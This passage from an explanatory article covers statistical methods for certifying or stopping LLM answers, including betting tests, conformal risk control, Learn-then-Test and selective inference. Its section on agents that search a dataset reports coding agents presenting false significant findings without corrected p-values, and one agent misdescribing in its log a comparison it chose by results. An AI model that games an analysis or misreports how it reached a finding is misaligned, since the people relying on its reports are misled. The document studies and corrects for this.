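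The gambler uses a reward model to help set the stakes, betting more on an answer whose samples score well. This speeds up certification if the scores are informative. If they are not, the bets are worse and the search takes longer, but the guarantee still holds because no choice of stakes makes an unfavorable game profitable on average.

With the best stakes, an account needs roughly log(20)/d samples to reach $20. Here d measures how far the answer's share θ is from one half:

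d = θ log(2θ) + (1 − θ) log(2(1 − θ)).

An answer the model gives 90% of the time needs about eight samples, and one it gives 60% of the time needs about 150.

Singh and Chowdhury tested the method on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and up to 512 samples per problem. They estimated each answer's true share from all 512 samples. By that estimate, every answer the method certified had a majority at all tolerances up to 40%, so the statistical guarantee held easily. But with the tolerance at 10%, 5.5% of the certified answers were wrong. Nearly all of these must have been answers that the model gives more than half of the time.

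Answers certified late were less reliable. With a limit of 24 samples, 99.2% of certified answers were right, compared with 94.5% when the limit was 512. The average search lengths imply that the method certified about 53% of problems within 24 samples and 65% within 512. If the longer searches continued the shorter ones, only about three quarters of the answers certified after the 24th sample were right. A late certificate is a sign of a narrow majority, which is more common on hard problems.

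Certification can still help a model decide when to abstain. In this experiment, the system also answered problems when it could not certify an answer, and 78% of all its answers were right. If it had declined those problems, it would have answered about 62% of all problems correctly and 4% wrongly. Because CITE's requirement is weaker, it certified answers to more of the same problems (86% instead of 65%), but only 84% of those certified answers were right.

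### Stopping with a prior

A Bayesian rule can stop sampling sooner if the developer knows roughly how the model's answers are usually distributed. In *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026) take the typical shares of the most common answer, the second most common and so on from earlier questions. Their rule stops when the probability that the leading answer is the model's most frequent one exceeds a chosen level. The exact calculation becomes impractical when there are many different answers, but they prove that a simpler rule, which counts only the top two answers and groups the rest, stops just as early when the required confidence is very high.

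If the model gives only two different answers, the Bayesian rule stops sampling once one is far enough ahead. When the more common answer has a share of 70%, a lead of four is enough for 95% confidence. But if its share on a new question is really 55%, the same rule picks the less common answer 31% of the time. The betting tests avoid this weakness because they use no such prior, but they usually need more samples. Like those tests, the Bayesian rule is designed to identify the model's most frequent answer, whether or not it is right.

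### Stopping a single chain

In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) apply betting to one chain of thought. They divide each chain at its blank lines and make the model give an answer at every break. Their best-performing signal counts how many breaks in a row the answer has stayed the same, up to eight. The gambler bets that this stability score will be above its slow-moving average, and when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α, the system stops and gives the current answer. A second gambler bets that stability will fall, and if that gambler's wealth reaches its threshold first, the system gives up on the question.

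The first gambler's null hypothesis is that the stability score does not tend to rise above its average. If that is true, the chance of ever stopping early to give an answer is at most α, by Ville's inequality.

The betting rule saved computation. Across three models and four sets of mathematics problems, full chains were right 72.6% of the time. Using at most half of the tokens, the betting rule reached 57.4% accuracy, while the best competing rule, whose threshold was set on 50 labelled problems, reached 44.1%.

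It did not keep the rate of wrong answers below α. With α at 10%, 26% of all chains stopped early on a wrong answer when the full chain would have ended on the right one. With α at 1%, about 13% still did. These figures exclude chains that stopped on a wrong answer and would also have ended on one.

These results are consistent with Ville's inequality, which applies only when the null hypothesis is true. It was false for most of these chains, because a model's answer usually settles as it reasons, which raises the stability score above its average. Under the null hypothesis, the average final wealth could not exceed $1, but it ranged from $158 to $1,118 across the combinations of model and problem set. Lee and colleagues also prove a weaker limit for such cases, equal to α times the average final wealth. Even with α at 1%, this limit is at least 158%, which is uninformative because a probability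 can't exceed 100%.

A rising stability score means that the model has started to repeat an answer, so the score would have risen while gpt-oss-20b kept returning to 2005 as the year of Mylopoulos's fellowship. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers the signal, not whether the answer is right. For uses that need a strict limit on wrong answers, they recommend adding a calibration step.

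### Betting on whether an answer is right

To certify that an answer is correct with an anytime-valid test, a developer would have to start from the null hypothesis that the answer is wrong. Each check the answer passes could then count as evidence against that hypothesis, but the developer can work out how much it should count only by knowing how often wrong answers pass that check, given the results of all the earlier ones.

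The check in Han's worked example accepts every right answer and 30% of wrong ones. At fair odds, passing it once multiplies the gambler's wealth by about 3.3, and failing it loses everything. If the developer assumes that repeated checks are independent, three passes raise the wealth from $1 to $37, and the test certifies the answer at the 5% level. But the checks overlap, so 9.5% of wrong answers pass all three, and every payout after the first was too large.

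With payouts that account for this overlap, the wealth would reach $20 only after five passes. If a fifth of all wrong answers always passed, the wealth could never exceed $5, however many checks were run. The developer can't tell from the search which case applies, and has to measure how often wrong answers pass on questions with known answers.

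## Corrections that set the stopping threshold on questions with known answers

A developer who has questions with known answers can run the whole search on them, count the wrong final answers, and raise the stopping threshold if there are too many. This treats the search as one procedure, so the developer doesn't need to work out how much each check is worth. The developer also doesn't need to adjust for the number of checks, because the error count already includes any false acceptances that extra checks cause.

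In the mixed example, where half of the questions were unanswerable, tests on single tries suggested that 14% of accepted answers were wrong. The full search of up to twenty tries would have given about 69 wrong answers on 199 such questions. The stricter threshold from the Bonferroni correction would have reduced that to about five.

Statisticians call the questions with known answers the *calibration set*, although the aim here is to limit errors, not to match confidence to accuracy. A threshold can produce few errors on a few hundred questions by luck, and a developer who tries many thresholds may well pick one that did. Conformal risk control and Learn-then-Test account for this in different ways.

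### Conformal risk control

Suppose a system draws 16 chains per question, takes a vote, and gives the winning answer only if its share of the vote exceeds a threshold. Conformal risk control sets the threshold in three steps:

1. Collect n questions with known answers, of the same kind as the system will face, and run the complete search on each.
2. For each possible threshold, count the questions k that the system would answer wrongly.
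3. Choose the lowest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the target α.

With 199 questions and a 5% target, a threshold is allowed if it results in at most nine errors, since (9 + 1)/200 = 5%. If a threshold of 60% results in twelve errors, 65% in nine and 70% in six, the developer chooses 65%.

The chance that the system answers the next question wrongly is then at most 5%. If the developer also knew the answer to that question, they could choose the lowest threshold that gives at most ten errors among all 200. The next question is equally likely to be any of the 200, so its chance of being one of those errors would be at most 10/200. The developer doesn't know the answer, so they allow only nine errors among the other 199, which keeps the total at ten or fewer even if the system gets the next question wrong. The threshold they choose is therefore at least as high as the one they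 would choose if they knew the answer, and raising the threshold can only turn answers into abstentions.

That last step holds for a vote but not always for a search that stops at the first accepted candidate. If the first candidate is right and scores 0.8, and the fifth is wrong and scores 0.95, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 changes the answer from right to wrong. The proof for conformal risk control then no longer applies, although the method may still work well in practice.

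*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to votes over 16 chains, giving more weight to chains that a scorer rated highly. It used 200 calibration questions and averaged the results over 20 random splits of the data. The tests covered five combinations of model and problem set, with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and a small DeepSeek model. Average wrong-answer rates were 4.2% to 5.0% with a 5% target and 8.9% to 10.7% with a 10% target.

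### Learn-then-Test

Conformal risk control limits the error rate only on average over calibration sets. A particular set may contain unusually easy questions and lead to a threshold that is too low. In Gu and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-8B on hard competition problems, the wrong-answer rate averaged 4.6% but exceeded the 5% target in 45% of the random divisions. A developer usually calibrates once and may want a guarantee about the chosen threshold.

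Learn-then-Test provides one by treating each threshold as a hypothesis to test. The null hypothesis is that the threshold's true error rate is above α. If the threshold makes k errors on n questions, the test calculates how likely so few errors would be at an error rate of exactly α:

P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k),

where Bin(n, α) is the number of errors in n independent questions. The threshold passes if this probability is at most 5%. With 199 questions and a 5% target, four errors are few enough, because four or fewer would occur only 2.7% of the time. Five are too many, because five or fewer would occur 6.4% of the time. Conformal risk control allowed nine.

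Testing many thresholds on the same questions is another case of multiple testing. One solution is to fix the order in advance, from strictest to most lenient, and stop at the first failure. The procedure can then approve a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance. This limit holds for any number of thresholds, so no further correction is needed.

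The developer can then be 95% confident that the chosen threshold's true error rate is at most α. The proof does not assume that stricter thresholds make fewer errors, so it also applies to a search that stops at the first accepted candidate. However, with a 5% target, Learn-then-Test needs at least 59 calibration questions even if the system makes no errors, while conformal risk control needs 19.

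### Thresholds for stopping a single chain

*Conformal Thinking* uses a related method to set its upper threshold for answering and its lower threshold for giving up. The lower threshold rises as the chain uses up its token budget, so the model must become more confident to continue. A fixed lower threshold would end a chain only when confidence was low or falling. Each threshold has its own error limit. An error at the upper threshold is stopping on a wrong answer. An error at the lower threshold is giving up on a question that the model would have answered correctly later. This second error counts for more if the model's answer would have been right at more of the remaining steps.

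The main test used Qwen3-8B on 1,011 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The problems were divided at random 40 times, with 50 used for calibration each time. Both kinds of error stayed below their targets across the range tested. Without the correction for the small calibration set, the average error was still acceptable, but many individual divisions went over the target.

The lower threshold was most useful when at least half of the questions were too hard for the model to solve. With only an upper threshold, many chains on those questions never reached it and ran to the limit. Adding the lower threshold saved tokens at similar accuracy. Giving up early on such questions can also prevent wrong answers, as in the mixed example.

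The correction in *Conformal Thinking* is cruder than the test above. It adds a safety margin of

√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

to the observed error rate, where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 50 questions and δ at 5%, the margin is 17 percentage points, so no threshold could qualify for a 5% target. The paper also chooses among several stopping signals, such as confidence and the number of tokens. It notes that a search over many options calls for a larger margin but does not apply one.

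Dong and colleagues used Learn-then-Test with four Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on five sets of mathematics, science and general questions. They compared a fixed token budget with a learned rule that estimates from the model's interim answers whether it is safe to stop. They aimed to keep the error rate at or below 5% with 95% confidence. On new questions of the same kind, the average error rate was at most 3.4% with the fixed budget and 3.6% with the learned rule.

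The fixed budget saved 20.5% of tokens on average and the learned rule 22.7%. Four rules that each used a single signal, such as confidence or repeated answers, were certified together and saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of 15 combinations of model and question set. A signal that sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer can meet a 5% target only with a strict threshold, which stops few chains early.

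### Which error each guarantee limits

A 5% guarantee can refer to different kinds of error. Dong and colleagues limit the share of questions that the model would have answered correctly with its full chain but gets wrong when stopped early. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right 59% of the time with full chains and 57% with the learned stopping rule. The rule met its 5% target even though 43% of its answers were wrong, because questions that the full chain also gets wrong do not count.

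In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) aim to stop long chains on questions that lack necessary information, while limiting how often the system interrupts the model on questions that have an answer. Every 250 tokens, the system calculates how often phrases such as "impossible to determine" have appeared so far. The developer records the highest value for each calibration chain and sets the threshold so that few of these maxima exceed it. With 199 calibration chains and a 5% limit, at most nine may exceed the threshold.

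Using the maximum accounts for every check, since a chain crosses the threshold at some check exactly when its maximum does. But the guarantee doesn't cover wrong answers. The question about Mylopoulos's fellowship has an answer, so interrupting gpt-oss-20b would count as an error, while letting it reply "2005" would not.

A guarantee that limits wrong answers as a share of all questions is easily confused with one that limits them as a share of the answers given. If a system answers 20% of all questions and gets 5% of all questions wrong, a quarter of its answers are wrong.

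Gu and colleagues limit the wrong-answer rate. Their results show how much the other rate can vary when this one is on target.

| Problems and model | Target | Wrong-answer rate | Questions answered | Error among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5% | 4.2% | 80% | 5.1% |
| MATH-Hard, Qwen3-8B | 5% | 4.6% | 45% | 9.8% |
| MATH, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5% | 4.7% | 28% | 16.8% |
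| MATH, Gemma-4-E4B | 10% | 8.1% | 26% | 31.5% |

Lowering the target does not always help. At a target of 5%, the system with Gemma-4-E4B abstained on every question because all 16 chains too often agreed on a wrong answer. Any vote threshold strict enough to exclude those errors would exclude every answer.

Some of these errors may come from the answer key. On 35 of 1,300 MATH problems, Qwen3-14B's chains all agreed on an answer that was marked wrong, but at least 24 of those answers were right. The automatic grader had rejected equivalent forms, such as −0.25 for −1/4. With a 2% target, the system abstained on everything in 90% of the random divisions.

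*Conformal Thinking* uses both quantities. Its main method limits the wrong-answer rate, which is the share of all questions on which the system stops at a wrong answer. According to an appendix, the lower threshold could break the guarantee by filtering out more right answers than wrong ones. That can raise the error rate among answers given but not the wrong-answer rate, because giving up on a question never adds a wrong answer.

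### Limiting the error among answers given

Conformal risk control as described above cannot limit the error rate among the answers a system gives, because a stricter threshold may remove more right answers than wrong ones. Learn-then-Test can limit this rate if the developer calculates it using only the questions that the system answers.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used questions with known answers to set the stopping threshold in their method, PriceCheck. Five models, all fine-tuned from the same 8-billion-parameter model, had answered problems from MATH-500, and 99 of their 2,326 answers were wrong. The researchers tested 23 acceptance rules that combine different checks. One rule had a model solve the problem again several times and accepted the original answer if enough new solutions agreed with it before too many disagreed.

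They set a target error rate of 1.5% and divided the 5% chance of a false certificate equally among the 23 rules. With these settings, even a rule that makes no errors must accept at least 406 calibration answers to qualify. In all 15 divisions of the data, at least one rule qualified, and the chosen rule's error rate on new answers stayed below 1.5%. On average, the chosen rules accepted 76% of answers.

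The model's own confidence was much less useful than agreement with a new solution. When asked whether a proposed answer was correct, the model approved 73% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, so its approval multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only 1.3. A new solution agreed with 80% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones, so agreement multiplied the odds by about 9. Neither of the two confidence scores qualified in any division, even with a 2% target.

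These results come from an easy case, since only 4% of the answers were wrong to begin with. The test also requires independent calibration answers, but many were for the same problem and tended to be wrong together. The real confidence is therefore lower than 95%, although the observed error rates were good.

The researchers also knew these problems when they designed the 23 rules. When they repeated the experiment with separate problems for choosing and testing the rules, a rule qualified in only 10 of 20 attempts. A developer who keeps adjusting a system after seeing its calibration errors has the same issue and needs new calibration questions at the end.

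### Averages over questions

All of these guarantees are averages. Suppose calibration on the mixed example sets a threshold that accepts 0.4% of wrong candidates and 61% of right ones. With up to twenty tries, the overall wrong-answer rate is 4.2%, which meets a 5% target, but the rate on the unanswerable questions alone is 7.7%. Answers accepted on the twentieth try are rare, but about 93% of them are wrong.

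In this example, a model that stated 92% confidence in every answer would match its average accuracy but be badly overconfident about the late answers. The Bonferroni threshold would keep the wrong-answer rate below 5% even on the unanswerable questions, provided the false-acceptance rate at each look stays the same.

### New questions, longer budgets and other models

The guarantees assume that the calibration questions are a fair sample of the questions the model will be asked. If a tenth of the new questions were answerable instead of half, the wrong-answer rate in the example would rise from 4.2% to 7.0%. With real question sets, the scores of wrong answers may change too.

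Gu and colleagues set thresholds on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and applied them to the harder competition problems in MATH, then did the reverse. The table shows the wrong-answer rates for a target of 5%.

| Model | Set on GSM8K, used on MATH | Set on MATH, used on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 15.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 34.1% | 0% (answered nothing) |

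Qwen3-1.7B was about equally accurate on both sets, which may explain why its thresholds still worked. For the other two models, moving to harder problems caused far too many errors, and moving to easier ones made the system too cautious.

Dong and colleagues found the same pattern. For 44 pairs of question sets, they calibrated stopping rules on one set and applied them to the other with the same model. The learned rule adapts to each question, but it exceeded its 5% error target in 18 pairs, as often as the fixed budget did. Error rates reached 45% with the learned rule and 51% with the fixed budget. Nearly all the failures came from moving to questions that needed longer reasoning chains.

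Stopping thresholds set on one group of questions work better on new questions for some signals than for others. Xie and colleagues set all their thresholds on GSM8K and tested them on four sets of mathematics questions. Their phrase-counting rule wrongly interrupted 3% to 6% of answerable questions. The same method applied to a confidence score wrongly interrupted up to 20%, depending on the set. A classifier trained on the internal activity of two larger models wrongly interrupted 31% to 41% on the two sets that differed most from GSM8K. Words such as "impossible to determine" probably mean much the same in any problem, whereas a confidence score depends on the task.

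*Conformal Thinking* reports a more favorable result for the move between AIME and GPQA, the set of difficult science questions. Error rates stayed below their targets, probably in part because the safety margin was wide. When the calibration chains were short and the new ones long, the upper threshold still worked fairly well, but the lower threshold caused too many questions to be abandoned too early because its schedule depends directly on the usual chain length.

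Allowing more tries can break the guarantee even on the same questions. In the example with a 4.2% wrong-answer rate, raising the limit from 20 tries to 100 without changing the threshold would raise the rate to 17%, because the calibration did not count errors from the extra tries. Lowering the limit would not raise the rate in this example, because it only turns some answers into abstentions.

Changing the model, like changing the questions, can change the false-acceptance rate. Lee and colleagues, whose e-process method for early stopping needs no labelled questions, tested thresholds that *Conformal Thinking*'s method had set for Qwen3-8B on AIME. These thresholds gave substantially lower accuracy for the same number of tokens when used with other models or other mathematics problems.

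Recalibrating on the new questions usually solves the problem. It brought the average error rate back below 5% in all 44 of Dong and colleagues' pairs. With a 10% target, Gu and colleagues needed only 25 new questions to bring the average wrong-answer rate to between 5% and 9%. However, with Gemma-4-E4B on MATH, the system then answered only 19% of the questions.

A developer cannot tell from the system's answers alone that something has changed. Dong and colleagues recommend regular audits on a sample of questions with known answers, in which the model also finishes its full chain on each question. If the error rate is too high, resetting the threshold for a 5% error target at 95% confidence again requires at least 59 labelled questions of the new kind. With only 25 or 50, their procedure allows no early stopping, so every chain runs to its end.

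## Corrections that separate search from testing: fresh evidence and replayed searches

A calibrated threshold limits how often a system is wrong on average, but it cannot show whether a particular answer from a long search is right. To check that, a developer can test the answer with evidence the search did not use. Statisticians call this *sample splitting* when they look for a hypothesis in one part of the data and test it on the other.

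Suppose the best of the 100 fair coins landed heads nine times in ten tosses. If the analyst tosses that coin ten more times, the chance of nine or more heads is 1.1%, the same as for a coin chosen in advance, because the first ten tosses don't affect the next ten. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, this test doesn't require the analyst to know how many coins there were.

For a model's answers, this means choosing an answer with one score and judging it with another score, source or tool that played no part in the choice. The HumanEval experiment, for example, used one set of tests to pick a program and a much larger set to judge it.

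### Rescoring the winner

Suppose the first score of answer i is qᵢ + eᵢ and a second score is qᵢ + fᵢ, where qᵢ is the answer's true quality and eᵢ and fᵢ are noise. The winner has the highest first score, so its e is usually positive. But its f averages zero if the second noise has mean zero and is independent of both quality and the first noise. In the earlier example with 16 answers, where quality and noise both had a standard deviation of 1, the winner's first score averaged 2.5 above the mean. Its second score would average 1.25 above the mean, which is the winner's true lead.

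*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* studied systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on test questions. When a system reused the same 16 questions throughout, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on 600 other questions. Rescoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the measured improvement, but noise still left individual estimates off by about 6 points.

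Splitting scarce evidence also makes the results less precise. With 200 test questions and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. Using half of the questions to choose the winner raises the standard error of its score on the other half to 4.6 points and makes the choice less reliable. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of selection in randomized experiments, found that the uncorrected estimate often had the lowest total error when one option was clearly best. The bias was already small in those cases, so splitting mainly added noise. A fresh score is most useful when many candidates are close.

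### Why a second score from the same model may not help

When a model scores an answer, part of its error recurs every time it scores that answer, and the rest changes from run to run. The highest-scoring answer tends to have benefited from both parts. Scoring it again with the same model redraws only the part that changes. If both parts are normally distributed and the recurring part makes up a share r of the error variance, the second score keeps, on average, a share r of the first score's overestimate. With 16 equally good answers and r at 80%, the top answer's first score is on average 1.8 standard deviations of the error too high, and its second is still 1.4 too high.

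Lasting errors seem to be large. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores for the same response varied two to four times as much between three judge models as between ten runs of one judge. If the disagreements between judges reflect lasting errors, those errors account for at least three quarters of the error variance. Some of that variance doesn't affect which answer is selected, because a judge that is equally lenient toward every answer still picks the same winner.

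*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score answers to 29 questions 50 times. About 45% of the variance in scores was random variation between runs, which is drawn anew each time the same judge scores an answer. The remaining 55% may combine real differences in quality with the judge's consistent errors, and repeated scoring cannot separate the two.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays several times each. Averaging a model's repeated grades made them more stable but not more accurate. Models that agreed about equally well with human graders on which essays were better still differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 in how harshly they graded. Adjusting a model's grades using 30 to 100 human-graded essays removed most of the error that such an adjustment can remove.

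Using a judge from another model family may not solve the problem either. When Zhou had judges from several families assess the same 1,920 programs, best-of-16 selection distorted scores across the families. Whether a judge overrated or underrated the selected programs depended on how strict its instructions were, not on whether the programs were correct. Committing to their own solution first helped judges that could solve the problem, but it made the smallest judge, which could not, do worse.

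### When an AI agent searches a dataset

The comparison with statistics is literal for an AI agent that analyzes data, because the agent tries statistical tests or comparisons on a fixed dataset. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, had Anthropic's Claude Code look for better ways to combine forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. Three separate runs carried out 661 experiments on data up to 2016. Shin collected the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the runs had ended, and scored each run's best method on them once.

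On the old data, the three methods had forecast errors 14%, 49% and 19% lower than those of a simple average of the forecasts. On the new data, the first two methods' errors were still lower, by 6% and 19%, but the third's was 9% higher. Shin warns that a model may have memorized some of the new data during training.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich looked for a correction that lets the agent use all of the data. In *Inference After Coding Agents* (2026), they simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment program, each with 2,000 participants. The program had no effect on any of nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, after 6 or 12 months. They gave each dataset to four agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, encouraged them to explore it, and asked for one compelling, defensible finding.

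A *p-value* is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is at most 5%. A test chosen in advance would therefore be significant in about five of the 100 trials, but the agents reported significant findings far more often.

| Agent | Reports with a significant finding | Tests the agent counted (median) | Significant findings that the agent corrected for multiple testing | Corrected p-value near the start of the report |
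|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 96% | 10% |

(The last three columns cover only the reports with a significant finding.)

In related trials, the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's chosen analyses on new data that contained no effect, and only 4% to 6% of the results were significant. The tests themselves were therefore sound, and the false findings came from choosing which analysis to report. The number of tests poorly predicted how often this happened, since the agent that counted the fewest tests reported the most false findings.

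### Why the agents' own corrections failed

Most agents corrected for multiple testing somewhere in their reports, but they never returned a corrected p-value for their main finding. The openings of 85% of GPT-6-Luna's significant reports and 35% of Claude Opus 5.5's included no concrete reason to doubt the finding.

Moving the corrected p-value to the headline would not have been enough, because the agents counted only the tests they ran. The Bonferroni correction is valid only if the analyst fixes the list of tests before seeing the data, and the list must include every analysis the analyst might have reported if the data had been different.

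Gunsilius and colleagues used data from a well-known 1994 study of minimum wages and employment in fast-food restaurants to show how much the list can vary. GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests on the full data. When the researchers reran it on random subsets of the restaurants, it counted between 6 and 194 tests, and in at least a quarter of the reruns it reported an analysis not among the original 26.

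Correcting for the tests an agent lists can hide a real effect, even when the list is too short for the correction to be valid. Correcting for 26 tests raised the p-value of GPT-6.1-Sol's finding from 0.027 to 0.70. In 49 simulated trials with a real effect, the agent reported the same analysis each time but corrected for multiple testing in only 40. By the agent's own account, 30 of the 49 findings remained significant. A correction based on how the agent selects that analysis would have kept 39 significant.

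### Multiplying the p-value by a selection ratio

Such a correction is a form of *conditional selective inference*. It considers only the datasets that would have led the analyst to choose the same analysis, and calculates how often that analysis would be significant by chance among them. It therefore needs no list of tests.

Let u be the p-value that the agent reports, and let p be the p-value that the same analysis would give on a random dataset without an effect. The corrected p-value is the chance that p is at most u, given that the agent chooses this analysis. By Bayes' rule,

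Pr(p ≤ u | chosen) = Pr(p ≤ u) × Pr(chosen | p ≤ u) / Pr(chosen).

If there is no effect, a valid test gives a p-value of at most u with probability u. Therefore

corrected p-value = u × λ, where λ = Pr(chosen | p ≤ u) / Pr(chosen).

The ratio λ measures how much more often the agent chooses the analysis when the result looks at least as favorable as the one it reported. For example, if u is 0.03 and λ is 2.42, the corrected p-value is 0.073, so the finding is no longer significant.

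Counting datasets gives the same result. Among 10,000 datasets without an effect, the analysis gives a p-value of 0.03 or less on 300. Suppose the agent chooses this analysis on 1,000 of the 10,000 datasets (10%), including about 73 of those 300 (24.2%). A reader who sees this analysis is looking at one of the 1,000, and 7.3% of those have a p-value of 0.03 or less.

If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same. If the agent chooses the analysis only when its p-value is u or less, λ is 1/u and the corrected p-value is 1, so the result provides no evidence.

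### Rerunning the agent to estimate the ratio

An agent, unlike a human researcher, can start again with no memory of what it found. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate λ in three steps:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's final analysis on each. Separate the subsamples on which the p-value is at most u from the rest.
2. Restart the agent with the original prompt on subsamples from both groups, and record how often it chooses the same analysis in each.
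3. Calculate λ from the two rates and multiply the reported p-value by it.

No person appears more than once in a subsample, because agents notice oddities such as duplicate rows and may change their behavior. The restarted agent describes its own analysis, then compares it with a description of the original to decide whether the two are the same.

In one application, GPT-6-Luna analyzed surveys from 46 countries on immigration and support for welfare. It reported that people in countries with more immigrants were less supportive of helping the unemployed, with a p-value of 0.0123. It had compared six kinds of welfare support and chosen this one because it had the clearest negative estimate. In its log, however, it described the comparison as a check on breadth that did not depend on the results.

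The researchers then restarted it on 1,000 subsamples of 16 countries. It chose the same analysis on 15.8% of the favorable subsamples and 6.4% of the others. Weighting these rates by 0.0123 and 0.9877 gives an overall rate of 6.5%, so λ is 2.42. The corrected p-value is 0.0299, which is still significant.

The ratio depends on the task as well as the agent. On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose its original analysis in about 90% of reruns whether or not the result was favorable, so λ was 1.00. The same model had reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials. A developer therefore cannot measure λ on one task and apply it to another.

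### What the correction assumes and costs

The method assumes that the prompt was fixed before anyone saw the data. If a researcher reads a first result and asks the agent to try something else, restarting the agent does not reproduce the researcher's part in the selection. The method also assumes that the agent's code and descriptions are accurate, that the final test would be valid if chosen in advance, and that the people or other units in the data are independent, and it does not cover time series.

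Two further assumptions concern the agent's behavior. It must choose the original analysis often enough for the reruns to measure the rates. It may not do so with a prompt such as "find me something interesting", which can lead to a different analysis almost every time. Its choice must also depend on the results at least as strongly in the subsamples as in the full data. The agent may miss an effect among 200 people that it would notice among 2,000, and λ would then be too low, which more reruns would not fix.

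Most of the time goes to rerunning the agent. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as its code took to run. The main simulation used 640 reruns per finding, and the minimum-wage application used 3,000. Using a small pilot to decide how to divide the reruns between the two groups cut the number needed by a factor of three to five.

The table shows how often the method left a false finding significant.

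| Who chose the analysis | Datasets | Significant before correction | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule that usually picks the smallest of six p-values | 400 | 22% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6-Luna, simulated trials | 99 | 98% | 5.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna, data from three published studies with a fake treatment | 102 | 97% | 5.9% |

The 22% is the rate the rule implies. All three corrected rates are close to 5%, but the second represents only five datasets, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials, the agent never chose its original analysis again. The method counts such findings as not significant, so some of its success comes from findings it could not assess.

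The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. When the program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the effect in 79% of trials, while the corrected test found a significant result in 50%. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%.

### Picking the best of many benchmark results

Resampling also works for leaderboards, where the top model has usually had some luck with the tasks. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate this luck by repeatedly drawing a smaller random set of tasks and ranking all the models on it. They measure how far the top model's score on each set exceeds its score on the full benchmark, then average the excess and scale it down to match the full number of tasks.

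On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, this adjustment lowered the score of the two tied leaders among 173 models from 79.2% to 78.3%. The 0.9-point drop is small, but it is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025. To test the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the method reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

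Developers make a similar choice when they try many prompts and report the best result. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly splits the test questions, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them. Scoring the best prompt on the same questions used to select it gave results 1 to 3 points higher on average than this method. Part of the gap arises because the method averages over good prompts instead of picking one.

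These corrections account for luck in the choice of tasks, but they don't remove the persistent errors of a language model that grades the answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between judges adds an error that adding tasks cannot reduce.

### A question without a dataset

There are no rows of data to resample for the question about Mylopoulos's fellowship. The only evidence gpt-oss-20b had was what it retained from training, which is the same on every run. Asking it the question 1,000 times would show how often it answers 2005. But to calculate λ, a developer would also need to know how often it would answer 2005 if that date were wrong and the model had learned from different evidence. Measuring that would require retraining the model many times on different data. There is also no p-value to correct, because a remembered date doesn't come with a valid test.

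A model that answers from retrieved documents is an intermediate case. A developer could restart it on random subsets of the documents, but documents often contain text copied from one another, so they are not independent.

For a single closed-book question, the remaining option is outside evidence, such as the AAAI's own list of fellows. Suppose that a source confirms 95% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, whichever candidate the search produces. Confirmation then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 95. In the mixed example, where half of the questions were unanswerable, confirmation would raise the probability that an answer is right from 4% to 80% if it was accepted on the tenth try, and from 86% to 99.8% if it was accepted on the first. The answer from the longer search is still less certain, but the developer does not have to adjust the source's error rate for the length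 of the search.

The source must not contain the same mistake as the model. If the model learned a wrong date from a widely copied web page, an online search may find the same page, and the agreement would add little evidence. The source must also be separate from the search. If the system searches again after every rejection and checks each new candidate against the source, the source becomes part of the acceptance rule, and each further wrong candidate is another chance for the source to accept a wrong answer. A source that gives the answer itself avoids this problem, because the system can replace its candidate with the year the source gives.
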